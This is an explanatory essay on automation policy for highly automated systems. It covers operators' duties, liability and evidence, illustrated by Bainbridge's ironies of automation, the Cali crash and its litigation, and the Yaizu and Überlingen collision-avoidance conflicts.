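# Automation policy for highly automated systems: human responsibilities, liability for failures and evidence

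## What an automation policy has to settle

An automation policy is a statement by an organisation, a regulator or a legislature of why and how far a machine takes over a task, what people must still do, who answers for failures and what evidence counts when a case is judged. Airlines write such policies for their pilots and parliaments write them for drivers, though rarely under that name. They matter most for highly automated systems, which carry out most of a task while people supervise, stand by or are absent. The operator is the person who runs or supervises such a system at a given moment, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or a driver.

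Amaldi and Smoker (2013), in *An Organizational Study into the Concept of Automation*, looked for a policy of this kind and found that public life mostly lacked one. They had made the same argument in a 2012 conference poster, *The problem is not over-automation but lack of automation policy*. Much of the study's material came from staff workshops at NATS, the UK air traffic service where Smoker worked. By a policy they meant a declaration of the rationale for automating, future plans and the strategies for reaching the intended goals. Above all, they wanted an account of how reaching those goals would affect society, "from legal responsibilities to moral and socio economic issues". They considered two common reasons for automating inadequate: that the technology is available, and that it suits a particular task. The abstract of a later version, *An Organizational Study into the Concept of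 'Automation Policy'* (Amaldi and Smoker, 2019), adds that such a declaration implies what everyone expects of both the human and the technical parts of the system.

Their evidence was thin. It consisted of the opinions of one organisation's staff and some invited experts, and they called their conclusion a working hypothesis. This does not undermine the definition, because the definition lists what an organisation ought to be able to state before it automates, and a reader can judge that list without relying on the workshops.

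A judge, an insurer or an accident investigator would need an automation policy to settle what people must do in each situation the system can get into, who is liable when it fails, and what evidence will be used to decide. Amaldi and Smoker dealt with duties at length and named legal responsibilities, but they left out evidence. It belongs in the policy because someone has to choose before an accident which events the system logs, how long the logs are kept and who can read them, and a court cannot make those choices afterwards.

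How much of this a policy can settle depends on who writes it. An airline can assign duties to its pilots and decide which data to keep. It can also agree with a manufacturer on who will bear the cost of a claim, but that contract does not bind an injured passenger and cannot transfer a prison sentence from one person to another. A regulator can usually set duties and demand records. Only legislatures, and courts case by case, can decide who is liable to third parties. A company's automation policy therefore always relies partly on a prediction of how courts will rule.

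### Degrees of automation

"Automated" is too coarse a word to hang duties on. In the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, the term means that a device or system independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. This makes automation sound like a substitution, with the machine in and the person out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had already warned against this picture: automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They divided a task into four stages and let the designer automate each to a different degree. Amaldi and Smoker illustrate the stages from aviation:

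1. Acquiring information. The system gathers data and may highlight what seems relevant, leaving the rest accessible.
2. Analysing it. The system works out what the data mean, for instance by projecting where aircraft will be. At a higher degree it hides information, temporarily or for good, or sorts traffic problems into an order of priority.
3. Choosing an action. An airliner's flight management system calculates the trajectory that costs least in fuel and time, and does it better than pilots can. Some air traffic tools propose several solutions and leave the choice to the controller. More advanced ones would offer little choice or none.
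4. Carrying it out. A controller's computer can send a ready-written clearance straight into the aircraft's flight management system.

The stages reveal a problem that a single scale from manual to automatic hides. Suppose software does most of the analysis and a person makes all the choices. Although she formally makes the decision, she bases it on information that someone else's filter selected. What the filter should show depends, as Amaldi and Smoker point out, on the situation, its history and what the observer expects. They also doubt that automated choice will ever consider all the factors a human decision-maker would weigh, so they would leave the operator free to refuse the proposed action. Studies of the airborne collision-avoidance system show that pilots do not always follow its advice unless they can check it against other conditions.

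The model is a limited guide to who should do what. Amaldi and Smoker thought that it might mislead engineers into believing that a fairly simple algorithm could allocate tasks between people and machines. It leaves out how operators cooperate and how they adapt a tool to the work, which the literature calls "finishing the design". One old study found that maintenance workers used their tools informally on almost a third of the occasions observed. Duties written from the design documents alone will therefore not quite match the work people do.

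The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the September revision of a document that the engineering standards body first issued in 2014. The table uses the names from the previous edition, SAE International (2021), but its descriptions follow the 2026 wording.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
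|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, supervises continually, intervenes when necessary |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises continually, intervenes when necessary |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under defined conditions | Drives after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
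| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives under defined conditions and deals with its own failures | Need not drive while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives wherever and whenever a human could | Need not drive |

At Level 2, the driver must watch the road the whole time, even if the car does all the steering and braking. At Level 3, she may stop watching but must be ready to resume control within a set time if the car sends a takeover request. The car can handle problems without her only from Level 4 up.

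SAE attaches the level to the feature in use, so one car can change level several times in a trip. The 2021 edition gives the example of a Level 3 traffic-jam feature that does all the driving on a congested motorway and needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. If the same car has a Level 2 feature for open motorway, the driver must watch the road while that feature is on but not while the traffic-jam feature is on. After a crash, the first thing anyone needs to know is which feature was on at each second, and usually only the car's own data records this.

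The SAE levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, whatever the person actually does. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, "still has the role of driver". This is a sensible way to define a duty, but it does not show whether people can perform it. SAE also states that the document defining the levels is not a safety standard.

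An automation level also does not fix a driver's duties in a given country. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), mainland China prohibits hands-free driving in both Level 3 and advanced Level 2 systems, while the United States never formally prohibited it. S&P Global also assigns liability by level, to the driver below Level 3 and to the manufacturer from Level 3 up. This is probably a fair summary of how carmakers think. S&P Global lists liability among the reasons BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the 2026 version of its 7 Series, along with a price of €6,000 to €7,000, weak demand and narrow operating conditions (the roads, speeds and weather for which the system has approval), so it is unclear how much liability mattered. As a statement of law, the division goes too far, because SAE's levels are a vocabulary and liability depends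 on each country's statutes and courts.

### The legal terms

Responsibility for a task is a duty that exists before anything goes wrong, such as watching a screen or answering an alarm. Liability for a failure means having to pay for the harm or take the punishment afterwards. The two often fall on different people. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on his round, the driving was his responsibility, but in most legal systems his employer has to pay.

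Liability can be civil or criminal. In a civil case, the injured person (the claimant) sues for compensation. In a criminal case, the state normally prosecutes and the court can punish. In English and American courts, a claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a civil court may order an operator to pay compensation even after a jury has acquitted him. In some countries, such as France and Italy, victims can join the criminal trial and claim compensation there. An employer or insurer can pay damages for an operator, but he has to serve any criminal sentence himself.

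To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, and caused harm as a result. With automation, the difficulty is mostly in showing the second, because it is hard to say how quickly a reasonable person would notice one fault in a system that has run correctly for eleven months. Written duties help because courts in many countries consider an employer's own rules as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care required.

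Strict liability does not require fault, so the keeper of a tiger is liable if it bites someone, however good the cage was. Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product, and the defect may lie in how the factory built one item, in the design of every item, or in the warnings and instructions. Lawyers often class it as strict because the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. For design defects, the difference from fault-based liability can be small, because many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care. An instruction such as "The operator must monitor the system at all times" can both give the operator a task and give the maker a defence.

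When several parties contribute to one harm, apportionment divides the responsibility among them, usually in percentages. If a court values an injury at $1,000,000 and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the maker of a machine, 30% to the employer who ran it and 20% to the injured woman, she recovers $800,000. Where the law makes the two defendants jointly and severally liable, she can collect all of it from the employer, who then has to pursue the maker for $500,000. If the maker is bankrupt, the employer has paid for 80% of the harm despite having only 30% of the responsibility.

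All of this assumes that someone can establish what happened. When nobody can, the side with the burden of proof loses, usually the claimant or the prosecutor. A presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, requires the court to treat a fact as true until the other side disproves it, so it can reverse that outcome. A legislature could tell courts to presume that an automated car caused any crash in which its system was on, or that an automatic log is accurate. Either rule would decide many cases without addressing who ought to be liable. Courts also distinguish admissibility, which is whether they may consider an item of evidence at all, from weight, which is how much the item counts once admitted. A judge might admit a manufacturer's log but give it little weight because only the manufacturer could read it.

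### One missed alarm

An automation policy has to settle the operator's duties, who is liable for failures and what evidence is kept, because a gap in any one of these weakens the others. In an invented example, software doses the chlorine at a waterworks, and at night one operator watches the screens for four plants. At 3.10 a.m. a faulty sensor leads to an overdose. An alarm sounds, one of sixty that night; the operator responds at 3.40, and forty people fall ill. If the company's manual tells him only to "monitor the system", a court has no standard for judging his thirty-minute delay, and so no easy way to divide the fault between him, the company that gave him four plants and the maker whose alarms all sound alike. The log doesn't help, because nobody knew which moments would matter, and it records when the software raised the alarm but not when the alarm reached his screen. If instead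 he has a duty to respond within five minutes and the log is complete, but the policy leaves open who is liable when one person cannot answer everything, his is the one clear breach, whether or not anybody could have kept the rule. The company then has no pressing reason to make the rule workable, and both company and maker have reason to hold back records of how often the night shift breaks it. If duties and liability are both clear, with the maker bound to pay for every sensor fault, but the log is overwritten after a day, the people who fell ill cannot prove a sensor fault and the operator cannot prove that the alarm never appeared on his screen. The loss falls on whoever bears the burden of proof, and nobody can check whether the night shift keeps the five-minute rule.

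## Airline automation policies and the Cali crash, 1983–2001

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that people mostly cannot follow an instruction to "monitor the system", like the one the waterworks operator had, and that automation also takes away the practice they would need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators run industrial equipment from a control room, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits.

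### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, which may not make a sensible job together. They usually have to check that the automatic system is running correctly and take over when it isn't.

Taking over from a computer requires skill, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly, in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long time watching a computer do this work, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. When operators have to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, and correcting it takes more skill than the everyday work they used to do.

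Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Bainbridge thought that people gain this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. Awareness of the plant's current state is even harder to replace. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this and acts on very little information.

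Bainbridge considered monitoring the more hopeless of the two jobs, although it looks easier. Vigilance experiments from around 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms therefore have to detect abnormal conditions, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator fill in a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

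Bainbridge also called monitoring "an impossible task" for a reason that would hold even if the person never got bored. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the task in the first place, it is also a poor test of the computer's decisions.

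Bainbridge's paper is short and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. Her argument is therefore strongest for very reliable systems, which she suggested may need the most investment in training. The argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to find where the ironies persisted.

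In an automation policy, a bare duty to monitor is therefore vague and impossible to keep through a night shift, so a breach shows little about whether the operator was careless. Operators need support from the employer and the designer to meet their duties, and most of Bainbridge's remedies are for those two to carry out. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if nobody can make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, so systems should fail obviously. Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Airlines wrote rules on manual flying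 much later.

### The first airline policies

Aircraft cannot shut down in the air, so airlines needed a policy on when pilots should take over from the automation. By the late 1980s, many airlines were flying aircraft whose flight management system could calculate the flight path and steer the aircraft along it through the autopilot. Airlines disagreed about when pilots should use such features and who should decide.

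Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, a NASA study, described how a rule ought to come about. An airline's management starts with a philosophy, an overall view of how it wants to run its flights. From this it derives policies, which are broad statements of how it expects people to do things. Procedures apply the policies to particular tasks, and each procedure should specify what the task is, who does it, when, how, in what sequence and with what feedback. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener added practices, meaning what crews actually do. For a routine landing in poor visibility, the chain might run like this:

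1. Philosophy: automation is just another tool to help the pilot.
2. Policy: the crew may use automatic features or not, within reason.
3. Procedure: before the approach, the crew decides how much automation to use, and this determines how to set up the cockpit.
4. Practice: on the day, the crew follows the procedure, shortens it or does something else.

They based this on cockpit observations, interviews with airline managers and pilots, and accident reports. They hypothesized that a written philosophy leads to procedures that pilots follow more closely. In an earlier count of 93 accidents that destroyed jet aircraft between 1977 and 1984, the leading crew-caused factor, at 33%, was pilots deviating from basic procedures. Degani and Wiener thought that label was misleading because it skipped the question of whether the procedure suited the conditions. For example, one airline's marketing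 department wanted captains to stand at the cockpit door and say goodbye to passengers, which left the first officer to run most of a normally shared checklist alone.

A specific procedure can work where a general duty to be careful does not. In 1990 the FAA knew of about four cases a month in which USAir crews strayed from their assigned altitudes. The airline then required the pilot who was not flying to enter the new altitude, say it aloud and keep a finger on the knob until the other pilot had repeated the altitude and touched the device too. Reported cases fell to less than one a month. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but crews could perform the duty and anyone could check that they had.

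Most airline managers could not state their philosophy when Degani and Wiener asked. As far as the two researchers knew, Delta Air Lines was the first to write one down, in a one-page statement that was in print by 1991. Its main requirement was that "Pilots must be proficient in operating their airplanes in all levels of automation." Pilots also had to know which level suited the situation and be able to switch between levels. Delta justified this by calling the pilot the most capable and flexible part of the air transport system, and it committed to following the statement in its training, manuals and aircraft purchases.

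The statement did not specify how much pilots should practise, although Bainbridge's argument implies that they lose proficiency at the lowest level of automation first. It ranked its priorities as safety, passenger comfort, public relations, schedule and economy, but did not link any of them to a level of automation. It also did not cover liability, records or what a pilot should do when he does not understand what the automation is doing. Leaving the choice of level to the pilot respects his judgement but also makes it easy to blame him for choosing wrongly. Airlines that preferred firm rules disagreed on them. Some required crews to use the flight director, a display that shows the pilot what attitude to fly, on every take-off, while one banned it below 3,000 feet unless the aircraft had guidance for sudden wind changes.

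Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, gave designers more of the responsibility in his 1991 guidelines for human-centred automation. He argued that because the pilot remains in command, the designer has to keep the pilot involved and informed.

No set of procedures covers every situation. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 disintegrated and disabled all the hydraulics. The captain asked his flight engineer for the procedure for controlling the aircraft, and the engineer answered, "There is none." The crew improvised, and well over half the passengers survived the crash landing at Sioux City. Bainbridge had already found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

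### The crash near Cali

American Airlines Flight 965 left Miami for Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995, nearly two hours late, with 163 people on board. This account follows the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, the Colombian aviation authority. Cali lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains up to 14,000 feet high, and its approach controller had no radar. The first officer, who had never been to Cali, was flying the Boeing 757, while the captain, who had flown there 13 times, handled the radio.

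At 9.34 p.m. the controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked the captain to report passing Tulua, a beacon at the start of the approach. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered that route in the flight management system. The software then removed every point in between from the display, including Tulua. Boeing had already developed a change that kept such points visible, but American's aircraft did not have it.

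Two minutes later the controller offered a straight-in landing from the north instead of the approach from the south that the crew had planned. The pilots agreed in a four-second exchange. The new approach saved time, but they now had to find another chart, reprogram the computer and lose height quickly. To steepen the descent, they extended the speedbrakes, which are panels on top of the wings. The captain asked to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon about two miles short of the runway, and the controller agreed.

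The approach chart marked Rozo with the letter R. One of the pilots entered R, and the computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier, the nearest first. He chose the first, a reasonable guess given that order, but it was Romeo, a beacon at Bogotá, 132 miles to the east-northeast.

Rozo was not on the list. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the printed charts and the navigation database, explained afterwards that the Colombian government had given the letter R to both beacons. The database followed an industry standard, ARINC 424, which does not allow two entries with the same identifier in the same country. Jeppesen had entered the beacon for the larger city first, under R. The computer then rejected R for Rozo, so the company used the full name, as the standard allowed. A pilot had to type ROZO to select the beacon, and the evidence indicated that neither pilot knew this.

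American Airlines required a pilot to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before executing a course change through the computer, but the crew did neither. In later simulator tests, entering R drew a dashed line that ran off the edge of the map display, so a check would probably have exposed the mistake. The aircraft turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain kept searching the computer for Tulua, which was already behind them. They then turned right to rejoin the line of the runway, but a mountain was now in the way.

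The ground proximity warning sounded at 9:41:15. The engines began to accelerate within two seconds and the crew raised the nose until the stall warning came on, but the speedbrakes stayed out. On the 757 they do not retract when the pilot applies full power, and the airline's escape procedure did not mention them. The voice recording ended 13 seconds after the warning began. The aircraft hit trees at about 8,900 feet, near the top of the ridge, and 159 people died. An initial study found that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting the climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact and still climbing, so it might well have cleared the ridge.

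Investigators reconstructed the wrong entry partly by luck. The flight data recorder stored the autopilot's modes and the position of the controls, but not what the pilots typed or which displays they had selected. Investigators found the R in the memory of a circuit card from the flight management computer, the only such card in the wreckage that they could read. Aeronautica Civil could not establish which pilot had entered it. American's investigators attributed it to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash* (1996). The airline's training records showed only passes and fails, so nobody could examine how either pilot had performed in training. Aeronautica Civil recommended that the FAA consider requiring recorders to store what crews enter, and that airlines keep fuller training records.

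All four probable causes in Aeronautica Civil's accident report concern the crew. It says they planned the approach badly and used the automation inadequately, did not break off the approach, lost track of terrain and beacons, and did not return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. The report lists the deleted waypoints and mismatched names only as contributing factors. RVS's *The American Airlines B757 Accident in Cali*, a formal causal analysis by a research group in Bielefeld, found fundamental causal factors that the report mentions in its text but omits from its list of causes. *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned* (Simmon, 1998) counts 27 errors, but the count does not settle who is liable for each.

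The fourth cause is the hardest to accept as a breach of duty. American had taught well over 95% of its pilots about a similar crash near Kathmandu in 1992, and had begun telling them to disengage the computer, partly or completely, when it was adding to their confusion. Aeronautica Civil concluded that such advice is insufficient and may not work when crews need it most, and that pilots who have lost awareness of their situation "cannot be expected to recognize that they have lost" it. It still listed the crew's failure to switch away from the computer as a cause. That is defensible if it means only that switching would have prevented the crash. It is much weaker as a finding that a reasonable pilot would have switched, because the rule applied only once the crew had noticed their confusion, and they were losing the ability to notice it. The rule about getting the other pilot's approval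 was easier to follow, and breaking it was the clearer fault.

### How the courts divided the blame

Passengers' families sued American in Florida. The Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international flights, capped what they could recover unless the airline had committed wilful misconduct, so the amount depended on how badly the pilots had behaved. In *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995* (S.D. Fla. 1997), Judge Stanley Marcus decided liability against the airline without a trial, holding that the crew's conduct was wilful misconduct and that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. A jury then decided only the amount of damages for the family of one passenger, Maria Constanza Piamba Cortes, and awarded $565,000. The federal appeals court in Atlanta overturned the award in *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999) because a jury should have decided the question of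 fault, as CBS News reported in *Cali Crash Case Overturned*.

The appeals court agreed with Marcus, however, that Florida's apportionment statute did not apply to the passenger's claim. American therefore could not reduce the family's compensation because others shared the fault. If it wanted other companies to contribute, it had to pursue them itself.

American Airlines and its insurers had already paid about $300 million to victims and families when American tried to recover part of it from Jeppesen and from Honeywell, which made the flight management computer, in a nine-week trial in Miami that ended in June 2000. American's lawyers argued that Jeppesen had stored the Rozo beacon in a different file from most beacons. The two companies replied that a pilot could have found the beacon by entering the right code, and that the pilots had made the mistake. According to the CBS News report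 *Jury: Crash Mostly Airline's Fault*, the jury found that the companies had produced a defective product, and assigned 75% of the responsibility to American, 17% to Jeppesen and 8% to Honeywell.

Applied to the whole $300 million, those shares would come to $51 million for Jeppesen and $24 million for Honeywell. The verdict did not set payments, but Flight International reported that further hearings would. Press reports of the verdict do not show what the companies eventually paid. American said it agreed with the verdict, according to Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash*. Most of the families had settled by then, so the percentages mattered mainly to the three companies and their insurers.

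The jury and the investigators considered much the same facts for different purposes. Aeronautica Civil treated the naming mismatch as a contributing factor and had no reason to quantify it. The jury had to assign percentages, but juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say why Jeppesen's share was 17% and not 10% or 30%. The percentages are evidence that a supplier can bear a substantial minority of the responsibility even when the operator made the obvious error and broke a written rule, but they would be a poor guide to later cases.

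### From paper charts to software

Jeppesen had faced similar claims before, in several cases about faulty aeronautical charts that American courts decided in the 1980s, including *Aetna v. Jeppesen*, *Saloomey v. Jeppesen*, *Brocklesby v. United States* and *Fluor v. Jeppesen*. According to *Liability and automation* (Marti, Lanzi and colleagues, 2011), the courts reasoned that a chart, like a compass or a radar direction finder, is an instrument of navigation that is dangerous if defective. It therefore counts as a product, and its producer is strictly liable for harm that a defect causes. Courts usually treat books, newspapers and consultants differently. An author who prints wrong information without being careless is not normally liable to a reader who relies on it.

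Extending the rule to navigation databases seems a short step, since they serve the same purpose as charts. But the Cali database differed from a misprinted chart in that its coordinates for Rozo and Romeo were within a tenth of a mile of the industry data. American complained that Jeppesen had stored Rozo under a name that did not match the printed chart. If that is a defect, then correct data can be a defective product because of the way people will look things up in it, and the same complaint could be made about a great deal of software.

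Marti and colleagues describe the dispute over strict liability for software. Supporters say that producers are best placed to prevent defects and can absorb or spread losses even when nobody was careless. A rule on misuse can shift some or all of the responsibility to a negligent user. Opponents fear that liability for all damage would slow innovation and drive producers out of the market, especially those who distribute free or open-source software. Opponents also say that insurers find software risks very hard to assess.

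The objections are weak for a navigation database, because airlines buy it under contract from a specialist that knows exactly what they use it for, and a warning about duplicate identifiers would have cost little. They are much stronger for a volunteer whose code ends up in a product he has never heard of. This suggests that liability should depend on who sells what to whom, rather than on whether software in general is a product. Case law was still uncertain when Marti and colleagues wrote in 2011, and a jury's finding in one trial does not bind other courts. Software licences also often limit or exclude what a customer such as an airline can recover from its supplier.

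Marti and colleagues also expect users of safety-critical software to be able to handle the most urgent tasks manually when it fails, because no complex program is free of bugs. This is sensible engineering, but it brings back Bainbridge's problem. If a court reduces the supplier's share of liability because the operator should have coped, it is relying on a skill that the supplier's product may have eroded.

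Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, regard blaming the human operator, as happened after Cali, as an old pattern. They traced the technical, social and legal history of autopilot and of cruise control in cars, and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. They therefore thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis, because courts would go on finding a person to hold responsible. They considered this a fault in the system, and wanted liability rules to reflect the part that designers and engineers play in an accident and how much more designers know than users.

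Cali supports them only in part. The investigators' probable causes fit the pattern, but a jury later assigned a quarter of the responsibility to the companies that supplied the database and the computer. The pilots had also broken a rule they could have followed, so any fair system would have put some of the blame on them. However, Jeppesen did know more about the database than the crew. It could say exactly why R meant Romeo, and its airway manual explained most of the naming rules. American's crew had no reason before the ground proximity warning to suspect that a letter on the chart stood for something else in the computer, and the recording ended thirteen seconds after that warning.

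## The Überlingen collision, prosecutions and accident records as evidence, 2001–2014

At Cali, nobody contradicted the ground proximity warning. But when a crew receives a warning about another aircraft, an air traffic controller may be giving them conflicting orders, and in 2001 the international rules did not make clear whether pilots had to obey the warning or the controller. Within eighteen months, such conflicts contributed to a near miss, in which two airliners passed about 130 feet apart, and a collision between two others. Prosecutors in Japan and Switzerland then charged air navigation staff, and controllers and pilots around the world objected.

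### How paired advisories work

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, or ACAS in the documents of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation rules. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the Überlingen collision, explains how it works:

1. The computer on each aircraft sends radio interrogations to other aircraft nearby. It works out another aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes and its bearing from a directional antenna, and it reads the altitude from the reply.
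2. From these it predicts where the two aircraft will be closest, and every second it recalculates how long they have left.
3. Above 20,000 feet, if the predicted vertical gap is too small, a voice calls "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest point. The crew should look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre on this call alone.
4. At 35 seconds the system issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".
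5. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and has five seconds to start changing the aircraft's vertical speed to 1,500 feet a minute. If this proves too little, a further advisory calls for 2,500.

If both crews follow their advisories at 1,500 feet a minute, the vertical gap between the aircraft grows by 1,000 feet in 20 seconds. If one crew flies level instead, the gap grows by 500 feet. If one crew flies against its advisory at the same speed, the gap does not grow at all, so flying against an advisory is worse than not responding to it. In 2002 the system did not transmit advisories to the ground, so a controller learned of one only if the pilots found time to report it by radio.

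### The near miss over Yaizu, January 2001

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo towards the path of a DC-10 from the same airline, which was cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller had cleared the 747 to climb to 39,000 feet because he had not realised that the paths crossed. He noticed the conflict when the 747 was passing 36,900 feet and the aircraft were about ten miles apart, according to *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) in ACAS II Bulletin, published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. He should have ordered the DC-10 to descend but gave the order to the 747, according to Aviation Safety Network.

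Both collision-avoidance systems issued their advisories at the same moment, "climb" for the 747 and "descend" for the DC-10. The word "climb" is audible behind the 747 pilot's reply to the controller. The 747's captain could see the DC-10's vapour trail and judged that descending would resolve the conflict. He also believed the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. He stopped the climb at 37,200 feet and started down. The DC-10's captain followed his advisory and started down too.

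Fifteen seconds after the first advisories, the DC-10's system called for a faster descent, and its crew extended the speed brakes. At 31 seconds the 747's system called for a faster climb, but its crew kept descending. At about 36 seconds the DC-10's pilots pulled up, the 747's crew descended harder, and the 747 passed underneath. An early press report by Fullbrook (2002) put the gap at 10 metres. The two aircraft carried 677 people. The 747's sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously, and threw a drinks cart into the space above the cabin ceiling.

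Investigators calculated that if the 747 had climbed as its collision-avoidance system directed, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the two aircraft crossed, about 2,000 feet above its actual altitude. They also found that, at that speed and height, pilots practically cannot judge another aircraft's motion by eye until it is very close. The captain's trust in the controller seemed reasonable, since controllers usually have the wider view. But this controller did not know that either crew had received an advisory, and had instructed the wrong aircraft.

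### The collision at Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two approached each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, controlled this part of German airspace from its Zurich centre under a letter of agreement.

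One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic. The schedule provided two, but the other had gone to rest, a practice that Skyguide's management had known about and tolerated for years. Work on the radar system that night had disabled the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft, and the controller did not know this. The main telephone lines were down and the backup line had a fault, so he lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus. To handle the Airbus, he also had to move between two workstations with separate radio frequencies. At 21:33:24 UTC, a controller at Karlsruhe got a warning about the Tupolev and the Boeing on his screen, but he could not reach Zurich by phone.

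To keep the aircraft properly apart, the Zurich controller had to send the Tupolev down by 21:33:49. He did so one minute later.

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:30 | | The crew have been discussing an aircraft on their display for over a minute | The copilot hands over control and goes to the lavatory |
| 21:34:42 | | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
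| 21:34:49 | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | The instructor tells the flying pilot to descend before the order ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | "Climb, climb", as the descent begins | "Descend, descend"; the captain complies within two seconds |
| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the climb advisory; the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order, then reports traffic at 2 o'clock when it is at 10 o'clock | Acknowledges and continues down | |
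| 21:35:10 | | | "Increase descent"; the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing's call | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | "Increase climb"; the copilot again points out the advisory | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev |

All 71 people died. The timings come from BFU's main text and the event table in its appendices, and the two differ by a second or two in places. A re-analysis titled *Final Report* also found minor ambiguities and inconsistencies in the English version of BFU's report. None of the differences changes the order of the decisive events.

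The Tupolev's instructor, who was also the pilot in command, had called for a descent before the collision-avoidance system advised a climb, so obeying the advisory would have meant reversing a manoeuvre that the crew had just started on a controller's order. A copilot with no official function on the flight questioned the descent. The two pilots at the controls had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator, because the airline had no simulator with the system. They also had little experience of flying with it in service, because Russia did not require it on domestic flights.

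The Boeing's crew reacted correctly, but the frequency was busy, so they could not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advisory. Both pilots then spoke at once, which garbled the start of the call, and a call from the Airbus drowned out the rest. The controller's radar did not show the Boeing descending until 21:35:24, so he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was still at 36,000 feet.

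An audible conflict alert sounded in the Zurich control room at 21:35:00, but nobody noticed it. A warning also went unheeded at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, when a monitoring system showed that a runway was occupied before an airliner hit a Coast Guard aircraft on it. Airways' *Haneda runway collision warning system alert missed* reports that the controllers did not notice or respond to the warning, and that they had neither full training nor formal procedures for it.

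TCAS can also reverse its advisories when one crew does the opposite of what its advisory calls for. The older version in use at Yaizu could not do this in such a case. Both aircraft at Überlingen had a newer version that could, but only when the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. They descended at nearly the same altitude and were less than 100 feet apart eight seconds before the impact, so this condition was never met.

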